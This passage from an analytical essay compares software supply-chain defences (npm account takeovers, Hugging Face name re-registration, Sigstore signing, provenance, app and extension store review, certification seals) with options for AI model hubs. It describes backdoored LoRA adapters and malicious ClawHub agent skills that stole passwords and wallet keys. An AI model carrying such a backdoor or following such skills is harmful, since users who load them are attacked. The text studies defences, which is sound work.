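| Junon's packages, 2025 | Phished the maintainer | Under an hour | Over 2 billion downloads a week |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Phished one account, then spread | About a day | Over 500 packages |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Took over a GitHub account, then spread | 42 minutes to the first public alarm | Over 450 million downloads a week |

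Attackers who stole accounts had to act quickly because the real owner could notice at any moment, while those who had the owner's consent had weeks or months. Waiting a week before installing any update would have protected users from every attack in the table that used a stolen account, but not from event-stream, The Great Suspender or XZ.

Detection on npm has also become fast because security companies scan new releases for suspicious code. StepSecurity flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes of publication. Model hubs have scanners for programs but no comparable routine check of weights. A backdoored adapter published from a stolen account might therefore go unnoticed until the account's owner saw the upload, and an owner who had left the hub would never see it.

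### Reusing abandoned names

In September 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that attackers on Hugging Face could sometimes get a trusted name without stealing anything. Programs find a model there by a path that combines the publisher's name and the model's name. When a publisher deleted an account, the name became available again. Anyone could then register it and create a model at the old path, and programs that still used that path would download the new model.

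Models transferred to a new owner were also vulnerable. Hugging Face redirected the old path to the new owner, but the redirect stopped working if someone else registered the old account name and created a model with the same title.

The researchers registered abandoned names for models still offered in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models. They uploaded files that opened a remote connection, deployed them through the services and gained access to the environments where the models ran. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names available for re-registration. After the researchers reported the problem, Google began checking daily for abandoned models.

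Hubs could retire names for good. Users can protect themselves if they specify a model version by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash changes and the program rejects the replacement. This check would also have blocked the templates that Mir2k substituted in November. But users get no corrections until they choose a new version, and the first version they choose still has to be safe.

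### How a signature works

A hash shows that a file has not changed, but not who published it. A digital signature links the file to its publisher, who signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. The weak point has always been the secret key, which publishers have to store for years without losing it or letting anyone copy it.

Sigstore, a free service from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), replaces the stored key with one that lasts a few minutes:

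1. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to that account.
3. The computer signs the file's hash and discards the secret key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

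The user's program recalculates the hash and checks the signature against it. It then uses the certificate and the log to confirm which account signed the file and that the signature dates from those ten minutes. Finally, it compares that account with the one the user expected. The whole procedure depends on this last step. The publisher of Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed its malware correctly under its own name, and only users who knew that the release should come from OpenAI could have told from the signature that something was wrong.

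In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A model usually consists of several files, so the tool lists them all with their hashes and signs the list. For an adapter, the list would include both the weights and the configuration file, so changing either would invalidate the signature.

### From signatures to provenance

Provenance is a verifiable record of how a file was made. On npm, it comes with trusted publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. A maintainer specifies which repository and automated workflow may release a package, and npm then accepts releases only from that workflow (GitHub, 2025). When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies it, and npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings. The project therefore doesn't need a permanent publishing password that an attacker could steal.

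If both the repository and the package are public, npm also automatically attaches a signed provenance record that identifies the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source code. Users can then check that the package came from public code, not from an unknown file on someone's laptop. This kind of check is designed to expose mismatches like the one in XZ, where part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code.

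Trusted publishing had a naming problem similar to Hugging Face's. It identified a repository by name instead of by its permanent number, so whoever controlled a repository of that name could pass as the approved source. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the flaw affected over 1,500 packages with more than ten million downloads in total. GitHub fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after the security company Bloom reported it.

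### Who signs, and who checks

Few publishers sign unless they have to. In 2024 Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four registries and found signatures on about 95% of files on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires them, but on less than 2% of files on Hugging Face, where signing is optional. Registry rules affected adoption far more than news of attacks did. Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since 2025, but one large company's practice is weak evidence of whether hobbyists sign their adapters.

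Trusted publishing on npm was still optional and unevenly adopted in August 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Some developers want authors to sign packages personally, but npm has declined this request for a decade, arguing that it would put off contributors. A hub with many hobbyists would face the same trade-off, though a signing step built into the upload page might take only one extra click.

Someone also has to check signatures, and on npm the check is optional. The last legitimate version of axios had a provenance record and the malicious one did not. VentureBeat points out that a tool that looked for the record would have detected this immediately, but the registry accepted the new version anyway. A hub could refuse unsigned updates to any adapter whose earlier versions had signatures. This would prevent a thief with only a password from updating those adapters, without affecting publishers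 who had never signed.

### Valid signatures on malware

Attackers have since obtained valid provenance for malicious packages. In May 2026, they submitted a proposed change to TanStack, a set of web development tools. TanStack's automated tests ran the change with too much access, which let it plant altered files in storage that the release process also used. During a later release, the attackers' code took the publishing token from the computer's memory (SLSA, 2026). They then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

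All 84 packages had valid provenance records. Unit 42 calls this the first documented worm to publish npm packages with valid records at the third build level of SLSA, the leading standard for software provenance. The records were accurate, since TanStack's release process had built the packages, but they could not show that someone had tampered with that process.

Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish more than 30 infected packages. They created temporary copies of the project with a fake release workflow and left the protected main version untouched. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that every trust control had passed. The keyv release in August also had valid provenance, which correctly identified the attacker's change as the source. Likhith explains that provenance can establish which version of the source code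 went into a package but not whether the owner approved that version. Investigators can still use the provenance record afterwards to trace every package built from the same change.

*Certified Malware* (2017), by Doowon Kim, Bum Jun Kwon and Tudor Dumitraș, identified 189 malicious Windows programs with valid signatures from 111 certificates. Attackers had stolen some of the certificates from software companies and obtained others by impersonating real businesses. The researchers also copied signatures from legitimate programs onto known malware. These signatures were invalid because they did not match the files, but many antivirus products stopped detecting the malware once it carried them. A hub that scanned signed adapters less thoroughly could miss malicious ones in the same way.

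Asking a person to confirm each release addresses the TanStack and keyv attacks more directly. Under GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), an automated workflow can queue a release for a maintainer to approve separately. If TanStack had used this, the attacker could have used the stolen token to queue 84 releases but not to publish them. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan before approving a release, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Most owners of stolen accounts would probably question a release they had not started, though a careless maintainer might approve a malicious one that looked routine. Approval would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and would have approved it.

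Separate approval would suit model hubs well, because publishers can confirm that they uploaded an adapter without being able to read its weights. Provenance is less useful for adapters than for code. A package's record leads to source code that a reviewer can read, while an adapter's record leads, at best, to the training data and script, which help only a reviewer who repeats the training. Even then, small numerical differences between computers can make an honest repeat produce slightly different weights.

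### Requiring publishers to identify themselves

Google is making it harder for app developers to start again under a new name. In August 2025 it announced that apps would have to come from verified developers to install normally on certified Android devices, which include nearly all Android phones outside China. The rule covers apps from websites and rival stores as well as from Google Play. Developers supply their legal name and contact details, register their apps and signing keys, and may have to show official identification. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule to other countries from 2027.

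Google's argument for the rule resembles Friedman and Resnick's. Google said that anonymous developers whose harmful apps it had blocked could quickly return with new ones, and that it found over 50 times more malware from internet sources outside Google Play than on Google Play. Verification establishes who made an app but not whether the app is safe, and Google compared it to an airport identity check, which is separate from the luggage search.

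F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, said the rule could end its project. It builds many of the apps it distributes, cannot force their authors to register with Google, and does not want to claim other people's apps as its own. Critics also object that Google, which runs the largest Android store, would decide who may distribute software through its competitors. Some developers, such as those who write tools for dissidents, have good reason to stay anonymous. They could be in danger if Google's records leaked or a government demanded them.

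Google has made two concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without official identification, but can distribute their apps only to a limited number of devices. Experienced users can still install unverified apps after passing several warnings and waiting a day. The delay is meant to stop telephone scammers from rushing people through the warnings.

The $25 registration fee for a full account would hardly deter someone who expects to make $5,000. Losing a verified identity is a larger penalty, unless the attacker can get another. Some will, by using stolen documents or paying someone else to register, as the buyers of fraudulent Windows certificates did. Verification also wouldn't have prevented the keyv takeover, since Jared Wray's identity was never in doubt. The Databricks figures suggest that such takeovers account for nearly all of the possible reach of malware on npm.

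Most known attacks on Hugging Face came from new accounts, as in the fake Qwen2 campaign, and identity checks would have slowed those attackers. A hub could limit the burden of these checks by requiring identification only for uploads that can run code. Anyone could then publish a plain LoRA adapter in safetensors format anonymously. An anonymous publisher could still upload a backdoored adapter, but an identity check would not detect the backdoor.

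## Review and featuring by the platform

A verified name shows who published a file, but someone still has to judge the file itself. Platforms can do this for users by reviewing files before admitting them, featuring the best ones and removing those that prove harmful. App stores and browser-extension stores have done all three for years. They have kept out a lot of bad software but have often failed when a product changed after approval.

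### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who checks an item before admission has only the file, its description and the publisher's account to go on, because nobody has used the item yet and there are no complaints. The reviewer can read a browser extension's code and run it on a test machine. With an adapter, the reviewer can check the format and base model and try some prompts, but can't read the weights. The approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so it is out of date after the next update. It can be out of date sooner if the software takes instructions from a server, because the publisher can then change what the software does without changing the file.

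When a platform chooses items to feature, it can consider their ratings, usage and publisher's history. In 2022, Google introduced a Featured badge for Chrome extensions. Google staff award it to extensions that are well designed and follow the company's technical guidelines, but users may easily mistake it for a guarantee of safety. The badge is attached to the extension's store page, so new versions keep it unless Google removes it.

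Moderators who respond to a complaint have the best evidence, such as a victim's account or a security company's analysis, but by then the harm may have happened. The publisher can get around their decision by uploading a copy under another name, as the publisher of the fake Qwen2 models did within days. The decision also may not help people who already have the file, because a model hub can't delete an adapter from someone's disk. Google, by contrast, can disable an extension inside users' browsers, as it did with The Great Suspender.

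### Google Play and other Android sources

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) gives some idea of how much a well-guarded store helps. It analysed four months of 2019 records from 12 million Android devices running one company's security software. It counted an app as unwanted if enough antivirus programs flagged it, so the category includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. Between 10% and 24% of devices encountered at least one unwanted app, depending on how many programs had to agree.

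Of the apps installed from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% for other app markets and 3.8% for web downloads. Amazon's and Vivo's markets were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other markets were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. Review probably explains part of the difference, but people who use other sources may also be looking for riskier apps, such as pirated games.

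The gap is narrower when measured by installs. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installs and 67% of unwanted installs, while other markets accounted for 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted ones. An install from another market was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Most unwanted installs came from Google Play because people got most of their apps there. An attacker who gets past the reviewers of a dominant store can reach far more people than one who publishes elsewhere.

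Google reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. It runs over 10,000 checks on every app, uses generative AI to help human reviewers, and checks apps again after publication. In 2024 it rejected 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 accounts, according to TechSpot's *AI-powered defenses help Google shield Android users*.

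Google takes its figures as a sign that its defences are discouraging attackers. But rejections would also fall if reviewers missed more bad apps, and an app can break a store's rules without spreading malware. Review should be judged by how many harmful apps get in, but Google can count only those that someone later discovers.

### Harmful extensions in the Chrome Web Store

Google's engineers vet Chrome extensions before they appear in the store, but Google still removed 10,426 for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023, according to *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024). That was about 4% of all the extensions in the researchers' records. Google removed another 15,404 for breaking store policies. The researchers used a private archive because Google doesn't keep one of deleted extensions.

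The extensions with malware had 280 million users in total when they were removed. Adding those that broke policies or had known security flaws brings the total to 346 million. These totals count anyone with two such extensions twice, so the number of people is lower.

Extensions with malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Some may have been harmful before that update, so Hsu and colleagues treat this average as a minimum. One extension, TeleApp, stayed for eight and a half years.

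Users could not have identified the extensions with malware from their ratings. Among rated extensions, the median score was 4.997 out of 5 for those with malware and 5 for those with no known problem. More than half of the extensions with malware had no ratings.

Google's reviewers also seem to have missed obvious copies. Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) found that 86% of rule-breaking extensions were extremely similar to items the store had already vetted.

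A model hub could avoid this mistake fairly easily by comparing the weight changes, BA, of each adapter it removes with those of other adapters for the same base model. An attacker can change a file's hash by altering a single number, but the weights would still be nearly identical. The same comparison would show when a supposedly new adapter is a slightly altered copy of a popular one, as it would be if someone had added a backdoor to another person's work. It would not catch an attacker who trained a new adapter each time.

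Attackers may also adapt to reviewers' priorities. Reviewers look more closely at extensions that request access to every website. Many extensions with malware instead listed Google's addresses country by country, and a quarter of them named at least 198 addresses. Hsu and colleagues suggest this may have been a way to avoid closer inspection.

Antivirus software would have been a poor substitute for Google's reviewers. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez found that antivirus programs detected only 1% of the extensions that Google had flagged as malware.

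### Badges on extensions that turned harmful

Koi Security's *Google and Microsoft Trusted Them* describes RedDirection, the company's name for a campaign exposed in 2025 that involved 18 Chrome and Edge extensions with 2.3 million users in total. Several were verified or featured in a store. One was a colour picker with a verified badge, more than 100,000 installs and over 800 reviews. It worked as advertised, but it also reported every page the user visited to a server that could redirect the browser. All 18 extensions started out harmless, and some stayed that way for years until an update added the malicious code. Chrome and Edge installed the updates automatically.

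Later that year Koi Security exposed a group it called ShadyPanda, whose extensions had reached 4.3 million users. One of them, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installs and both Featured and Verified status, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). It was one of five extensions that behaved normally for years. In mid-2024 an update made them download new code every hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. On 1 December 2025, other ShadyPanda extensions, with four million users, were still recording people's searches and the pages they visited, according to Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*.

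A case from June 2026 shows that reviewing every update would not be enough. Adblock for YouTube had over 11 million installs, a 4.4-star rating and the Featured badge, according to Island's *BadBlocker* (2026). Its developer could make it run any code on any website by changing one setting on a server, with no update for the store to review. The extension was meant to act only on YouTube, but it ran on every site and checked only whether "youtube.com" appeared somewhere in the address, so a bank's page could pass the check if its address contained that text.

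Antipov (2026), in *Значок Featured не спас*, reports no evidence that the developer had used this ability to cause harm. But the extension had changed owners since its launch in 2014, and Google had already removed three related extensions for malicious activity. The publisher's history alone was a good reason to reconsider the badge.

Adapters have an advantage here because a safetensors file can't fetch new instructions from a server, and a hub can tie its approval to the file's hash. Reviewers may still learn later that they missed something, and the adapter may behave differently when a user combines it with other adapters.

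As with likes, a badge should therefore apply to only one version, and an update should not have one until someone has reviewed it. The hub could review updates to badged adapters first and remove the badge from any version with a known fault, so that a corrected version doesn't look less trustworthy than the faulty one.

Stores often learn about harmful extensions from outsiders. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with over 1.6 million downloads, after the security company Stripe OLT found hidden code in it for collecting the addresses of sites users visited. The code was inactive by default, but SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) warns that people who had already installed the extension were still at risk. In October, Tuckner's *Searchjacked* (2026) identified 319 extensions, with 13.4 million users, that hijacked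 searches to earn referral payments from Yahoo and Bing.

### ClawHub, a registry that started with almost no review

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is the registry where its users share skills. A skill is mainly a page of instructions in ordinary language that tells the agent how to do a task, such as checking the weather. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one.

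Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It traced 335 of these to one operation, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). The skills stole passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers gave them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings to push them up the listings. The security company Bitdefender later scanned more than 10,700 skills and found at least 824 malicious ones, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

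*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had traced 1,184 malicious skills to only twelve accounts by 5 February. It attributes 677 of them to one account, while *ASTELD* attributes 354 to the one attacker it names. By either count, a few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. If ClawHub had held back each new account's second skill until a person had read the first, twelve rejections might have stopped the campaign. But nobody could tell those accounts from honest newcomers in advance, so reviewers would have had to check every new publisher. The attackers could also have started with a harmless skill.

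ClawHub then added automated scanning and some moderation. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the results. The number of skills had grown from 33,399 on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, and almost all of them carried results from three scanners. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

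To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it gave definite cause for concern, a broader test than whether it was malicious. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of the skills that people would have flagged. The other two caught 25% and 22%. People would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could still obtain, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

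Human reviewers could check everything the scanners flagged. At half an hour each, 24,148 skills would take about 12,000 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people. Users were not doing this work, since 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. A careful reader is also more likely to find problems in a skill than in an adapter, because a skill's instructions are in plain language.

### What human review would cost a model hub

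Wu and colleagues counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, and Düzgün's scan in November covered 3,273,389. The difference is 603,880 in nearly nine months, or about 68,000 a month. If each new repository took half an hour to review, and a full-time reviewer worked 160 hours a month, the hub would need

68,000 × 0.5 / 160 ≈ 212 reviewers

The platform would need more than 212 reviewers. The increase of 68,000 repositories a month is net of deletions, so publishers uploaded more than that, and the calculation leaves out holidays and updates. Reviewing the repositories already on the hub would take the same 212 people another four years.

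The hub could save work by reviewing only some repositories. The table is based on the assumptions that a tenth of new repositories are adapters, matching the rough estimate for the whole hub, and that new repositories eventually pass 200 downloads as often as existing ones do.

| What people review | Repositories a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every new repository | 68,000 | 212 |
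| Only those that pass 200 downloads | 9,800 | 31 |
| Only adapters | 6,800 | 21 |

Reviewing an adapter only after 200 downloads would leave the first 200 users unprotected, and an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by faking downloads for hundreds of worthless models. Reviewing every adapter avoids both problems and needs the fewest people. But publishers could escape review by merging their adapters into complete models before uploading them.

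Review is limited more by what a reviewer can detect in half an hour than by cost. At $60,000 a year each, 212 reviewers would cost about $12.7 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. In half an hour, a reviewer can notice that a supposed OpenAI release comes from an unknown account, that a repository contains a suspicious script, or that an adapter no longer refuses requests that its base model refuses. But even half a year is not enough to find a backdoor whose trigger the reviewer doesn't know, so a badge could give users more confidence than it should, even if the reviewers are conscientious.

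### Closed arrangements at Apple and Nvidia

Apple avoids most of this work by not running an open market in adapters. In 2025 it let app developers use the language model built into its devices and released tools for training adapters for that model. Anyone in its developer programme can train and test an adapter, but to ship one in an app, the developer needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants on request.

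The entitlement lets a developer use adapters but does not certify that any particular adapter is safe. Apple's arrangement protects users mainly by limiting what a bad adapter can affect. Users don't browse for adapters, because each app supplies its own and uses it only within that app. If an adapter causes problems, Apple knows which developer is responsible and can remove the app.

Each adapter also works with only one version of Apple's model. When Apple updates the model, developers have to retrain their adapters and distribute the new versions. This is expensive, but it means an abandoned adapter stops working on updated devices. On an open hub, an adapter abandoned years ago will still load if the user has the old base model.

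Nvidia's NGC catalogue offers models from Nvidia and from partners it has chosen, so Nvidia only has to know a limited number of publishers, and someone with a new account can't publish a model there. A hospital that needs a well-known model may prefer such a catalogue. It will be less useful to someone looking for an adapter that imitates a particular style of woodcut, because hobbyists make most of those.

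Neither company has shown that it can recognise a backdoor in someone else's weights. Both reduce the risk by limiting who can publish, and Apple also limits where an adapter can run. A platform that wants uploads from millions of strangers can't restrict who publishes, but the software that loads adapters could apply a limit like Apple's, for example by stopping an adapted model from running commands on the user's computer.

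### What the curator stands to gain

Platforms earn money from growth, and strict review slows growth. Suppose each extra adapter is worth $1 to a hub, a bad one causes $200 in losses, and the hub bears a twentieth of those losses through complaints and departing users. The hub then profits from admitting adapters without review as long as fewer than one in ten is bad. If it bore the whole loss, the limit would be one in 200.

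Sales commissions can also discourage a platform from removing a harmful product that sells well, because it would lose income. Hugging Face doesn't make its money from selling models, so it has little to lose by removing any particular one, but it does have a reason to keep the total number growing. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, wants 100 million people building AI on the platform within a few years.

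A curator may also favour its own products. 404 Media's *YouTube's ‘War’ on Adblockers Shows How Google Controls the Internet* points out that Google controls the advertising market, the Chrome browser and the extension store. Google therefore judges ad blockers that cost it money. Favouritism can't explain why Google mistakenly gave its Featured badge to Adblock for YouTube, which removed Google's own adverts. But the conflict of interest still makes it harder for users to know whether Google has removed an ad blocker to protect them or to protect itself.

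Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion raises the same concern about model hubs. According to Nusca, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because its founders wanted to stay independent. Nvidia sells the chips that run most AI models and publishes models of its own. As the hub's owner, it could promote models that run best on its chips. An analyst told Axios (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*) that Nvidia would also know, weeks before most other people, which models are becoming popular.

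Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's technology. The promise fits Nvidia's interests fairly well. An investor quoted by Axios argues that Nvidia gains when competition makes models cheaper, because customers then have more to spend on chips. Nvidia therefore has good reason to welcome other companies' models, but also to avoid anything that slows uploads. Hugging Face could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing its ranking rules and the reason for each removal.

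### The case for letting anyone publish

Kotzias and colleagues, who measured the harm from unwanted Android apps, also consider openness a major reason for Android's success, because it gave new developers affordable access. Model hubs have benefited in the same way. Reviewers with half an hour per model might have rejected many of the hidden gems that Kahana and colleagues found, since most were poorly documented.

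Strict admission can also push people towards more dangerous sources. Suppose 0.1% of a hub's adapters are malicious, review would cut this to 0.02%, and anyone who can't find what they want goes to a website where 3.8% are malicious, the rate of unwanted apps among Android web downloads. If a share x of users leaves, the average risk after review is

0.02% × (1 − x) + 3.8% × x

which is higher than the original 0.1% once x passes about 2%. On a hub where 3.2% of adapters were malicious and review cut this to 0.6%, about 81% of users would have to leave before review did more harm than good. Strict admission is therefore a better bargain for a platform already full of malware, as ClawHub was in February, than for one where malware is rare. Nobody has measured how risky the alternatives to Hugging Face are, so the 2% is only an illustration.

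Open platforms are also easier for outsiders to check. Düzgün could scan every public repository on Hugging Face without asking permission, and independent researchers exposed RedDirection, ShadyPanda and ModHeader. But researchers can lose this access even on a platform where anyone can publish. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, the public archive of its skills became inaccessible and the site stopped showing users' comments, although new skills kept arriving.

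## Certificates, labels and what they would have to certify

When a platform features or removes an adapter, users often have to accept its judgement without seeing the reasons. Publishers could give them more information by reporting what they tested and found, or by paying an outside laboratory to do so. In economic theory, sellers' own reports work surprisingly well if buyers can check them. Outside certifiers can help when buyers can't, but several have had incentives not to look closely.

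### Why silence should look bad

Suppose adapters have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every publisher knows their own score and can prove it for free. If nobody publishes a score, users assume each adapter has the average score of 0.5, so everyone above 0.5 gains by publishing their score. Users can then infer that the remaining publishers score below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 gains by publishing too. This cutoff keeps halving until only the publishers with the lowest scores stay silent.

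Economists call this process unraveling, and several analysed it between 1978 and 1981. The highest-quality sellers move first, as in Akerlof's spiral, but they reveal their quality instead of leaving the market. Yet many sellers disclose nothing, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of the field's main theoretical questions.

Cost is one reason. If proving a score costs c, in the same units as the score, a publisher at the dividing line t gains t − t/2 by disclosing. That gain equals the cost when

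t = 2c

At a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent. At 0.5, nobody discloses.

Many publishers also don't know their own score because they have never run a test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. Let p be the share of publishers who have tested. Users judge a silent adapter by the average of the untested ones, which is 1/2, and the tested ones below the line, which is t/2:

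t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

If half of the publishers have tested, t is about 0.41, and 29% of all publishers disclose. If only a tenth have tested, t is about 0.49, and 5% disclose. Users then lower their opinion of an adapter only from 0.50 to 0.49 when its publisher discloses nothing, so a publisher loses almost nothing by withholding a poor result.

Unraveling fails completely when users can't check the claims. A publisher whose adapter deserves a score of 0.1 can claim 1, so users learn to ignore such claims. A statement that an adapter has no backdoor has this problem, because nobody can confirm it. A false refusal test result is riskier to publish, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the test.

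Some businesses don't disclose official proof of their quality even when doing so is easy. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene inspection grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse grades generally disclosed less, as the theory predicts, but among those with an A, the best were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants were countersignalling, or showing that they had no need to prove themselves. A famous AI company might leave its test results off a model card for the same reason, which would make missing results even harder to interpret.

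### What publishers report about their models

Model cards are the main form of voluntary disclosure on Hugging Face, and few of them discuss risks. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024. About 15.9% had information about how the developer evaluated the model, and 2.2% had information about its risks or limitations. Nearly 450,000 models therefore had no information about risks or limitations. They can't all be the worst on the hub, so unraveling, in which all but the worst disclose, has clearly not happened there.

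The researchers then studied 7,902 open-source models with fuller records. Developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to also report risks. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models, those with high scores were less likely than the others to have documented risks. The leaderboard ranked models by accuracy, so testing a model for harmful behaviour would not have improved its rank.

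In an internal Hugging Face study that Chakraborti and colleagues cite, people found the risks section the longest and most difficult part of the model card to complete. A hub could make the section compulsory, but volunteers might then paste in a standard warning. The 2.2% figure counts models with risk information, whether or not that information is correct.

Privacy labels on phone apps suggest that a compulsory form can produce many wrong answers. Apple has required developers to complete a privacy label since December 2020, and Google introduced a similar one in 2022. Both rely mainly on what developers report. In 2022 Konrad Kollnig and colleagues published tests of 1,759 iPhone apps, about a fifth of which were labelled as collecting no data. Of these, roughly 80% contained at least one tracking library (code supplied by advertising or analytics companies), and about 69% contacted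 a known tracking server the first time they ran.

In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' own privacy policies, and found false or misleading labels in nearly 80% of cases. Some of these were probably honest mistakes, since developers often don't know what other companies' code collects or how the store defines "collect". Adapter publishers are in a similar position, because they have usually never seen the training data of the base model they built on. App labels are also easier to check than adapter labels, because a researcher can record what an app sends over the internet.

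### A seal that riskier websites wanted

An outside certifier could check claims for users. TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices in the 2000s. Companies paid it up to $7,999 a year and displayed its seal, often on the pages where visitors entered personal details.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. By Bayes' rule, a seal is good news only if

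P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman compared the certifiers' membership lists with safety ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. Its programs entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. They also used separate virtual computers to install the software sites offered and scan for spyware.

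| Privacy seal | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. By the rule above, a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less, because 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

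The seal attracted these sites rather than making them worse, because a site with bad practices to hide gains more from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's standards were too lax to keep it out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, which brought a tester 485 emails a week. TRUSTe had no rule against sending that many emails, so some of the sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have met TRUSTe's requirements. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct would not have known that the requirements were so narrow.

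TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. One source reported that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years.

Edelman suggests that users were slow to learn to ignore TRUSTe's seal, so sites still had reason to pay for it. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and later members benefited from the reputation those companies had given the seal. In July 1998 TRUSTe had 61 members, none of which SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and SiteAdvisor rated 3.4% of them untrustworthy. These figures are reliable only if a site's later behaviour is a fair guide to its earlier behaviour.

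TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true even if the certified sites were, as a group, worse than average.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews of members between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done most of the reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

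BBBOnLine, the other certifier in the table, examined applicants more carefully. It required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look safer than average, though with only three bad sites among 287 the difference could be due to chance. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine reported just 631 certificates in total, had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants.

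### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe earned fees only for the sites it approved. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, even an honest certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard.

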